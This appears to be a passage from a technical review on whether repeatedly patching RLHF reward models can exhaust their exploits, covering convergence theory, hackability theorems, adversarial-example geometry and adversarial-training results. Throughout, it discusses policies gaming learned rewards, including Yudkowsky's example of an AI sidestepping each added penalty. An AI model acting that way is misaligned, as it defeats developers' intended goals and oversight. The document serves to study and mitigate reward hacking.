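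- Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is the least amount by which the loss curves upward in any direction. A large value means that the data pin down the reward model firmly.

Suppose developers retrain two reward models, each on the data from its own policy. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them after retraining is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times the distance before. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

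this factor is below 1, every round brings them closer together, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any start.

Both outcomes can occur in a reward model with one parameter, its weight $\theta$ on length. The more it rewards length, the more its policy pads answers, and the more the labellers mark long answers down. Suppose retraining on the new comparisons gives a weight of $1 - \varepsilon\theta$. With squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition for convergence is $\varepsilon < 1$.

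| Round | Length weight, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Length weight, $\varepsilon = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −1.63 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 3.44 |

In the middle column the weight approaches 0.67. In the last column each correction overshoots by more than the one before, and the reward model alternates between favouring long answers and short ones. (Perdomo and colleagues use the same example with a plus sign, which makes the weight diverge in one direction instead.) At exactly $\varepsilon = 1$ the weight alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

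Developers can partly control how strongly the policy reacts to a change in reward. If a policy is trained to its optimum, raising an answer's score by $\delta$ multiplies that answer's odds against any other by $e^{\delta/c}$, where $c$ is the strength of the KL penalty. One extra point multiplies the odds by about 7 when $c = 0.5$ and by about 22,000 when $c = 0.1$. Wolf and colleagues used $c = 0.0001$, at which an extra thousandth of a point would also multiply the odds by about 22,000 if training reached the optimum. A stronger penalty or shorter training should therefore make the loop steadier and limit the damage in each round.

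Keeping some data that don't change with the reward model can also steady the loop. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share $\alpha$ of the data stays fixed, the factor shrinks to $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the divergent case above, suppose half the comparisons are fixed and support a weight of 1. The factor falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the weight goes 1, 0.25, 0.81, 0.39 and so on until it settles at 0.57. Adv-RM does something like this when it adds its patches to the original preference data. But fixed data also dilute the corrections, so the reward model may settle sooner at a point where it is still easy to exploit.

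Convergence to a stable point means only that retraining would return the same reward model. Perdomo and colleagues show that under similar conditions this model is close to the one with the lowest loss on the data its own policy produces, and the distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. That model still inherits any errors in the labels.

Neural reward models don't meet the conditions. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, gives different parameters but exactly the same scores. The loss therefore has many separate minima, which a strongly convex function cannot have. Even with a linear reward model, the Bradley-Terry loss is not strongly convex, because its curvature in the score gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)\sigma(-\Delta)$, which approaches zero as the gap grows. The curvature is 0.25 when two answers tie and 0.007 when one leads by 5 points, so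 the better the reward model fits the data, the more weakly the data constrain its parameters. A penalty on large weights restores strong convexity in the linear case but not in a network. Policies may also react abruptly, for example by switching from one template to another after a tiny change in score, which would require a large $\varepsilon$.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the three assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues prove this with examples in which retraining alternates forever. But a loop that doesn't meet the conditions may still converge. In their simulation of credit scoring, applicants adjusted three of their ten features to look safer. When the bank updated its classifier one gradient step at a time, the classifier converged for small sensitivities, even though none of the values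 tested met the theoretical condition for that method. With full retraining, the classifier diverged at large sensitivities. For neural reward models, the theory is mainly useful for deciding what to adjust when a loop starts to oscillate.

### Rewards that compare a policy with good examples

A more extreme design skips the labels and treats everything the policy writes as a bad example. The developers collect a set of good outputs and train a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish them from the policy's outputs. They reward the policy for outputs that the discriminator classifies as good, and they train the two models in turn. A generative adversarial network (GAN) works this way, which is the comparison Amodei and colleagues drew in 2016.

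*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to simulated robots with a method called VICE. The user supplies examples of success, such as images of an object at its goal, and each round adds the policy's latest behaviour as negative examples. The paper compared VICE with a classifier that was trained once, on successes and the behaviour of a random policy, and frozen. A four-legged robot that had to crawl 3 metres ended an average of 2.71 metres from its goal with the frozen classifier as its reward, and 0.64 metres away with VICE. Refreshing the negatives helped, as it does in iterated RLHF.

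The trouble comes when the policy succeeds. If $p(y)$ is the frequency of an output among the good examples and $\pi(y)$ its frequency under the policy, the best possible discriminator gives the output a probability of

$$D(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + \pi(y)}$$

of being a good example. VICE's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which for this discriminator equals $\log p(y) - \log \pi(y)$. If the policy produces a good output exactly as often as it appears among the examples, $D$ is one half and the reward is zero. If the policy produces it twice as often, the reward is −0.69, although the output is as good as ever. The discriminator has learned how common an output is relative to the examples, and once the policy matches them it has nothing left to say about quality. A policy that drifts away again will earn negative rewards until it returns, so the two may circle around the solution.

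One repair is VICE, which builds the formula for $D$ into the discriminator and supplies the policy's own probabilities, so the network only has to learn $p$. The learned $p$ can keep its information about success even when $D$ is one half everywhere. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) combines VICE with active queries to the user, who can confirm a success and so stop it from counting as a failure. The confirm step of the patching loop does the same.

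*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a policy to play chords along with a live musician and uses a discriminator to counter reward hacking. The discriminator learns to separate the policy's chords from those in a dataset, and the policy receives $-\log(1-D)$ in addition to its task reward, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the chords came from the dataset. A sequence that earns a high task reward through an unrealistic shortcut might have $D = 0.1$ and gain only 0.11 from the second term. When the policy's chords are as realistic as the data, $D$ is about one half and every sequence gains about 0.69, so only the task reward distinguishes them. The training schedule has two phases and adjusts the discriminator's updates using a moving average of the adversarial reward over the last three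 policy updates.

This design handles the loss of signal well because the discriminator is used only to catch outputs that look wrong. It suits music, where the main goal is to sound like the dataset. Language model developers usually want answers better than the ones they have, but a discriminator would penalize an exceptionally good answer for being unusual.

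## Whether there are too many failures to exhaust

Developers could label every answer correctly, keep every correction and avoid cycling, and still never finish patching if the reward model has too many failures. Several arguments, some informal and some theorems, conclude that it does, but a patched reward model doesn't always meet their assumptions.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, makes the informal argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He imagines an AI that maximizes human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage, but as it becomes more capable it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for administering heroin, so it switches to cocaine. When they penalize every prohibited drug, it starts to research a new one. Later patches lead it to consider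 paying humans to administer heroin, then running advertisements that persuade people to take it. The blocked plan was the best one by the AI's criterion, so the next best is probably a close variant that barely avoids the penalty.

Yudkowsky gives three conditions for this pattern. The AI must be searching for the option that best meets some criterion. The options must be too varied for anyone to check every one that resembles a blocked option, which would be possible in tic-tac-toe. The designers must also lack an exact test of what they want. Designers of chess programs have such a test because the rules define a win.

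RLHF meets all three conditions, but the argument also depends on how much each patch covers. In Yudkowsky's story, a penalty blocks only the category the programmers wrote down. A patch to a learned reward model is a training example, so it also lowers the scores of answers that share the exploit's features. Stuart Armstrong makes a similar argument in *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, its designers could ban breaking white vases, then blue ones, and so on for every colour. A robot that treated the bans as examples could infer that it shouldn't break vases at all.

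Armstrong leaves open whether this would work for subtler preferences. A commenter on his post points out that the answer depends on which rule is simpler. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so a learner will tend to find that rule. But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be a simpler explanation of the data than whatever they meant to reward.

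Another comment describes a real case in which the patches were rules, not examples. The rules of a naval wargame kept fuel tenders away from the fighting, so Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The tournament directors responded by slowing the swap. According to Lenat, their changes created more loopholes than they closed. One favored a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

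Yudkowsky doubts that examples would be enough, because he thinks human values have many independent dimensions and a set of labelled negatives is unlikely to cover them. Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes recreate it somewhere else, but doesn't claim that such problems are unsolvable. It compares them to early attempts to reason about burglar alarms in formal logic. An alarm suggests a burglar unless there was an earthquake, and researchers kept adding special cases like this until causal models captured the whole pattern compactly.

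That history supports both sides, because the special cases stopped multiplying once researchers had the right representation. For a reward model, the answer depends on whether its internal features already group exploits into families, and the evidence for that is mixed. Li and colleagues' patched judge learned to reject empty answers that their search had not supplied, but a new policy trained against Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model developed mostly different habits.

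Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in a comment that maximizing a goal minus a list of ad hoc penalties looks doomed. He saw this as a reason not to build systems that maximize an explicitly defined goal, and he expected reasonable developers to avoid such designs anyway. Yudkowsky suggests restricting an AI to approved kinds of plans instead of banning bad ones from an ever-growing set.

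### Agreement on every policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn a similar worry into a theorem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

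The theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. On this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three answers to a prompt have gold rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0. Under the reward model, a policy that flips a coin between the best and worst answers scores 1.5 on average, and a policy that always gives the middle answer scores 1. Under the gold reward, the first policy still averages 1.5, but the second scores 2. To be unhackable, the reward model would have to match the gold reward exactly, apart from a positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt.

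Restricting the policies doesn't help much. The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains an open subset, which roughly means that the probabilities of at least one policy can shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of all nearly optimal policies contains an open subset. So does the set of policies within a given KL divergence of a starting model, as long as the starting model gives every answer some probability. A KL penalty therefore can't make a reward model unhackable.

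For any finite set of policies, some non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions always exists. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only one is hackable because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning the other two.

The theorem applies to patched reward models, because no realistic number of patches will make the scores match the gold reward exactly. But it sets no lower limit on the harm. A reward model within 0.01 of the gold reward on every answer is usually still hackable, even though raising its score can lower the gold reward by at most 0.02. The definition of hackability also counts pairs of policies that no training run would reach. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and suggest measuring hackability by how likely training is to encounter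 the policies involved. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than the theorem.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a much weaker guarantee for its own repair method. The guarantee covers only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. If the repaired and true rewards are unhackable relative to this pair, optimizing the repaired reward can't increase it while leaving the true reward below the reference policy's. This is close to what developers want from safe optimization, and it doesn't require the two rewards to agree on every policy.

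### Features missing from the reward

A different theorem, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), does quantify the harm. The paper models a world where people value several attributes that compete for limited resources, and the reward includes only some of them. It proves that optimizing any fixed incomplete reward eventually pushes true utility below any given level, under three main conditions.

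- The optimizer continues until it reaches the highest possible reward, or raises the reward without limit if there is no maximum.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if the benefit of each attribute relative to its cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.

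Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, so utility is 16. If the reward includes only the first two, utility can rise at first, up to 20 when all four reach 5. But the reward is highest when the first two are about 7.1 and the others are zero, and utility is then only 14.1.

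The theorem doesn't cover a reward that changes over time, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse separately. In their analysis, a human observes the state of the world at regular intervals and then either replaces the reward or switches the system off. If there is no limit on how wasteful the system can be, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy any amount of an attribute the reward omits for a tiny gain in reward.

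The result is more encouraging if the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to raise one in the reward. The human should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resource. In the example, an attribute with value $s$ has a sensitivity of $1/(2s)$, so the first two start at 0.25 and the other two at 0.083. Rewarding the first two raises utility as long as the system stays near its starting point. The human then recalculates the sensitivities and updates the reward. If the system moves slowly enough between updates, utility is guaranteed to keep rising until the most sensitive omitted attribute is as sensitive as the ones in the reward. Here, that happens when all four attributes are at 5.

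They also prove that the process converges to the best possible state if the optimizer can hold every omitted attribute constant. In that version, each reward includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the optimizer trades one for the other.

A patching loop is closer to the interactive model than to the fixed one, because a patch can make the reward model respond to a feature it used to ignore. The interactive model's assumptions are still demanding. The human has to see every attribute, which fails when labellers can't tell that a source is invented. The reward then omits that attribute however many patches the developers add, and the problem in the first theorem applies to it. A KL penalty limits the damage because it keeps the policy from optimizing the reward completely. The condition on speed is easier to meet, and it favours refreshing the reward model after small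 policy updates over patching it many times in advance and then freezing it for a long training run.

### Errors close to most inputs

Research on image classifiers suggests another reason to expect many failures: even a tiny set of errors can lie close to almost every input. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. But a search that started from random points on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

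They prove that this doesn't depend on the type of network. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most approximately

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million. Eliminating 99.999% of the errors therefore only about doubles the distance to the nearest one. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so even a small cap around one pole comes close to most points.

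Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove bounds for a wider range of data. One of them concerns an attacker that changes only a few of an input's $n$ coordinates, such as pixels, each of which ranges from 0 to 1. Pick a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible inputs, and draw a random example from it. With probability at least

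$$1 - 2U e^{-k^2/n},$$

either the classifier gets the example wrong or changing at most $k$ coordinates changes its verdict. Here $U$ is the highest density of the class, which is 1 if its examples are spread evenly over all possible inputs. With $U = 1$ and 10,000 coordinates, changing 300 of them is enough for more than 99.9% of examples.

Neither result transfers easily to a reward model. The sphere bound depends on uniformly distributed data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which restates it, cautions that real images are not uniform on a sphere and may lie near a low-dimensional surface. Text is even more concentrated. If about 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 are plausible at each position, the density of an answer with $n$ tokens is about $5{,}000^n$ times the uniform density. With that value for $U$, the formula guarantees nothing until $k$ is about $2.9n$, which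 is more tokens than the answer contains.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that how concentrated the data is matters more than how many dimensions it has. They enlarged handwritten digit images to 3,136 pixels and compared them with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values. The photograph classifier was far easier to fool, even with adversarial training, because photographs vary in more complicated ways than digits.

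The bound also doesn't show that the reward model accepts bad answers, which is what an exploit requires. A sensible reward model rejects most possible strings of text, so "good" is the class that covers less than half of them. The bound then implies at most that good answers lie close to rejected ones. Those rejections may be correct, since changing a few words can ruin an answer, and a wrong rejection is not an exploit.

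The theorems also don't rule out eliminating errors completely. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network on the same spheres, and it classified every point correctly. Trained on only a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its 500 key parameters were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires. For handwritten digits, they constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of images, and the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, that distance was only 1.3, so its robustness could improve a great deal before its error rate had to fall.

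Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier can avoid their bounds if it is allowed to answer "don't know". A reward model could similarly give low scores to unfamiliar answers, though it would then underrate unusual good answers. The geometry is mainly a warning about testing, because a reward model can pass millions of random checks and still have errors that an attacker finds easily.

### Common failures and rare ones

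The number of failures matters less than how their frequencies are distributed. Suppose a reward model has 10,000 kinds of failure, and the developers patch the most common first. Suppose also that the frequency of each kind is proportional to 1/rank, so that the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. The share of failures left after $k$ patches is

$$1 - \frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k}{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{10{,}000}}.$$

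After 10 patches, 70% of failures remain. After 100, 47% remain, and after 1,000, 23.5% remain. Each tenfold increase in the number of patches removes about the same share of the original total, so removing the last quarter of failures takes nine times as many patches as removing all the others.

If each kind of failure is instead half as common as the one before, ten patches leave only 0.1%. Patching would then work very well even if there were infinitely many kinds of failure, so a large number of them doesn't show that patching is futile.

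Patches that cover whole families of exploits also help with the long tail. In the 1/rank example, if every patch also removed the next nine most common failures, 100 patches would remove as many failures as 1,000 patches that each removed one. The task probably affects which distribution is closer to reality, since Dynalize's discoveries tailed off in story writing but barely did in counselling.

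### Estimating what nobody has found

Developers can estimate how common undiscovered failures are without knowing what they look like. In this method, called Good-Turing estimation, they take a random sample of $N$ failures, sort them into kinds, and count the kinds that appear exactly once. If there are $N_1$ of these, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about $N_1/N$.

To see why this works, let $p_i$ be the share of failures that belong to kind $i$. The chance of seeing this kind exactly once in $N$ draws is $N p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$. Adding these up over all kinds and dividing by $N$ gives

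$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{N} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1},$$

which is exactly the expected share of failures whose kind has not appeared after $N-1$ draws. In the 1/rank example, a random sample of 1,000 failures would contain about 410 kinds seen only once, so about 41% of failures would belong to undiscovered kinds. In the halving example, one or two kinds would appear only once, and the estimate would be about 0.1%.

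The estimate applies only to failures drawn the same way as the sample, and attackers in a patching loop don't draw failures at random. Suppose two exploits each appear in one of every 1,000 answers, and the reward model gives the first a slightly higher score. An attacker that draws 10,000 answers and returns the highest-scoring one will almost always find both and return the first. Over 1,000 attacks, there is about a 96% chance that it never returns the second. The developers would then see one kind of failure 1,000 times and no kind exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. Once they patch the first exploit, the attacker will return the second almost every time.

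The estimate of zero was correct for the next attack on the same reward model, but the developers wanted a prediction for the next round. An attacker rewarded for variety would cause the opposite error, because it would produce more one-off failures than a policy would. Developers would get a better sample by choosing answers at random, without favouring high scores, and confirming which ones are failures. This takes far more labelling, and it measures only how often failures occur before optimization. The estimate will also be too high if developers count every wording of the same exploit as a new kind of failure.

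### Failures the policy can reach

The main reply to all these arguments is that a failure does harm only if optimization finds it. Best-of-n sampling gives a simple way to measure this. If a failure has probability $p$ under the starting model, it appears at least once in $n$ draws with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a failure that the starting model produces once in 10,000 answers, the results are as follows.

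| Draws, $n$ | KL divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$ | Chance that the failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | Over 99.9% |

If the reward model scores the failure above every honest answer, best-of-$n$ sampling selects it whenever it appears. The same reward model then almost never fails at $n = 16$ but usually fails at $n = 10{,}000$. A failure with a probability of one in a trillion would almost never appear at either $n$, and patching it would be wasted effort. Very large worst-case bounds, such as those from the eluder dimension, can therefore overstate how much patching a developer needs to do.

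Reinforcement learning can reach rare failures at a lower KL divergence than best-of-n sampling. Suppose the starting model produces a failure once in 10,000 answers, and the reward model scores that failure $8.17\beta$ higher than all other answers, which score the same. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Training to the optimum multiplies the failure's odds by $e^{8.17}$, or about 3,500, so the policy produces it 26% of the time, at a KL divergence of only 1.8. Best-of-16 sampling has the same KL divergence but selects the failure only 0.16% of the time. This is because best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Training can reinforce a failure only after the policy has sampled it, but a run that samples a million answers would include this one about 100 times. A KL limit that proved safe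 for best-of-n sampling may therefore not be safe for reinforcement learning.

Together, these calculations show how much extra optimization a set of patches makes safe. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are failures of some kind, every failure outscores every honest answer, and each patch removes its target completely.

| Failures patched | Best of 16 is a failure | Best of 1,000 is a failure | Best of 10,000 is a failure |
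|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Top 100, frequencies proportional to 1/rank | 7.3% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Top 1,000, frequencies proportional to 1/rank | 3.7% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| Top 10, each half as common as the last | 0.02% | 1.0% | 9.3% |

In the 1/rank case, a thousand patches reduce failures by a factor of about four, so developers can draw only about four times as many answers for the same risk. In the halving case, ten patches let them draw about 1,000 times as many. But both reward models fail under enough optimization, so calling either one robust makes little sense without stating how hard a policy will optimize against it.

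Arbital similarly predicts that anything developers had to patch until it worked will probably break at a much higher level of capability. In Yudkowsky's story, the plans involving heroin, cocaine and a new drug each appear only after the AI becomes more capable. Optimization pressure on a reward model rises if developers draw more samples, weaken the KL penalty or train for longer. Starting from a stronger model can have the same effect even if these settings stay fixed. A weak model might produce a plausible false proof once in a billion answers, and a strong one once in a thousand. The KL divergence would not reflect this change because it is measured from the new starting model.

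At each new level of optimization pressure, developers therefore have to attack the reward model again, at least as hard as the new policy will, and patch the failures they find. The number of patches needed depends on how quickly the frequencies fall from the most common failure to the rarest. Moving from the best of 16 answers to the best of 1,000 without raising the risk requires failures to occur about 62 times less often. If each failure is half as common as the last, six more patches are enough. If frequencies are proportional to 1/rank and no failure has been patched yet, about 8,550 of the 10,000 failures need patching.

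## Long-run results from classifiers and game-playing systems

Adv-RM stopped after two rounds of patching and Wolf and colleagues' simulation after four, too few to show whether exploits run out. Work on other systems has run longer. Researchers have trained image classifiers against attacks since well before 2017, one experiment on text ran for 20 rounds, and a Go program went through nine rounds, each with a newly trained attacker.

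### Image classifiers and the worst small change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define robustness as a contest over each image. The attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, and the network should still give the right label. If $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $L$ the loss and $S$ the set of allowed changes, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

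$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, the allowed change that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer minimum is the defence. Balcan and colleagues' direct method for linear classifiers has the same form, but a formula gives the worst change there, while an attacker has to search for it with a neural network. Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the limit was 8 brightness levels out of 255, and training used seven steps of 2 levels each.

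This is a patching loop with very short rounds. Each update uses new attacks on the current network, and each attacked image keeps its original label, so nobody has to confirm the failures. The attacker also seems strong. When Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, it reached similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

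Even so, their network labelled only 45.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% of unaltered images. With ordinary training, the same architecture labelled 95.2% of unaltered images correctly.

Later networks did much better. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images, using a larger network and 500 million training images, most of them synthetic. The attack accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that usually finds more failures than PGD. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 75.28% without training on more attacks, by adding a step that damps small variations in the internal features of an already trained network. That figure is the developers'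 own, and *VanillaBench* (2026) reports at most 64% under AutoAttack for the robust networks in its comparison.

Robustness still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* found that robust CIFAR-10 networks were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

Between 2017 and 2024, the share of images on which an attack succeeds fell from 54% to about 25%. This is real progress, but defenders are still far from eliminating successful attacks, even though the changes to each image are tiny and they know exactly which ones are allowed.

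### Overfitting to the attacks

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, that continuing adversarial training beyond some point makes a network much less robust on new images, even as it fits the attacked training images better. Ordinary training can usually continue for a long time without making a network worse on new data. This overfitting occurred on four image datasets and with two ways of measuring the size of a change to an image. Stopping early matched the gains of almost every then-recent improvement to adversarial training, and none of the other remedies they tried did significantly better by itself.

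A reward model could overfit to its patches in the same way, rejecting old exploits more and more confidently while becoming easier to fool with new ones. Bukharin and colleagues suspected something similar when more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made their policies worse. Developers can check for this by testing the reward model on exploits kept out of the training data, and they can stop training when it starts to do worse on them.

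Training against a weak attacker can cause a more extreme failure. The image attack that needs the least computation takes one large step instead of several small ones. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step attacks had no robustness against PGD, because the attack produces such a narrow set of examples that the network can learn to recognise them. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gives a clear example.

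| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step attack | 84.89% | 0.00% |
| Best of three modified one-step attacks | 79.81% | 42.43% |

These figures from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) are for CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8 levels. The network in the first row is more accurate on unaltered images, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would choose the network with no robustness. The other network's result also depends on the test used. It scored 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack, almost 9 points higher than under AutoAttack.

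Robustness to a strong attack may not extend to other kinds of change either. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded that limit. The classifier kept substantial resistance when they limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing tool, measures changes in three ways, on the grounds that testing with only one can hide a network's worst failures.

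### An estimated ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the loss with a formula. For perfect synthetic images, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ stays. Converted to accuracy, the formula levels off at about 90% under attack. Getting to that level, which is also their estimate of human performance, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$.

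To find out what the last 10% consisted of, three members of the research team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels. Some had become too ambiguous to identify, and others now clearly looked like a different animal or object. Assuming people would correctly classify every image that the network did, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

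So more than a quarter of the network's apparent failures were faults in the test. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. Neither 90% figure is precise, because the human study was very small and the ceiling comes from extrapolating far beyond any network yet trained. But wrong labels make up a larger share of the remaining "failures" as a system improves, as with the labeller who sometimes rejects good answers. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks used in training also produce mislabelled images.

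### Twenty rounds of failures in text

Experiments on text are closer to reward modelling, because the attacker can write anything and people have to supply the labels. Several use natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. Workers write statements they hope the model will get wrong, other workers check the labels, and the researchers retrain the model and repeat the process.

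*Adversarial NLI* (2019) ran three rounds of adversarial patching. In the first round, about one in five of the writers' statements produced a confirmed model error. Over all three rounds combined, fewer than one in ten did, and each confirmed error took the writers more attempts and more time. The third round added passages from new sources. The overall error rate rose slightly in that round, but it fell substantially on passages from Wikipedia, the familiar source. The patches therefore helped most on the kind of text they came from.

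*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) found a similar trend over four rounds of hate-speech detection with about 40,000 entries. Models trained on the later rounds were harder for annotators to trick and did better on a separate set of functional tests. The test results are better evidence of robustness than a drop in the annotators' success rate, which can also happen because they run out of ideas.

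Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, continued for 20 rounds. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages and collected 550 statements per round. They compared three groups of workers. One group wrote against a model retrained after every round, another against a model that never changed, and a third without a model. Experts wrote about 1,000 test statements, also without a model.

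Training on ordinary statements gave the most accurate model for the first four rounds, but then the benefit levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on statements from the first group made 26% fewer errors on the expert test than the model trained on ordinary ones. The workers fooled the retrained model less and less often, while their success against the fixed model stayed roughly constant. Their statements became more complex over the rounds, so the success rate is unlikely to have fallen because they had stopped trying.

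Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was levelling off. By then, the best model was right on 84.4% of the expert test, compared with 93.2% for individual human workers. It had seen about 700 examples for each of only ten passages, a setting where failures should be easy to exhaust. On two standard tests with other passages, it did no better than the starting model or a model trained on ordinary statements.

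Much of the benefit of the collected failures carried over to other models, though. A newer model reached 83.1% on the expert test when trained on the ordinary statements and 85.8% when trained on the statements from the retrained group, or about 16% fewer errors. Exploits found by Adv-RM transferred much less well between reward models, perhaps because its attacker targets the quirks of one model, while people tend to write statements that are difficult in general.

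### What got harder and what stayed the same

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) directly measured how much work a determined attacker would need, which a falling success rate doesn't show. They trained a classifier to reject sentences that continued a story by introducing an injury to a character. In the first round of attacks, contractors wrote continuations that introduced injuries but that the classifier accepted. In the second, a language model paraphrased these. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The three rounds added 18,910 training examples, which replaced an equal number of ordinary ones.

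| Measure | Before patching | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
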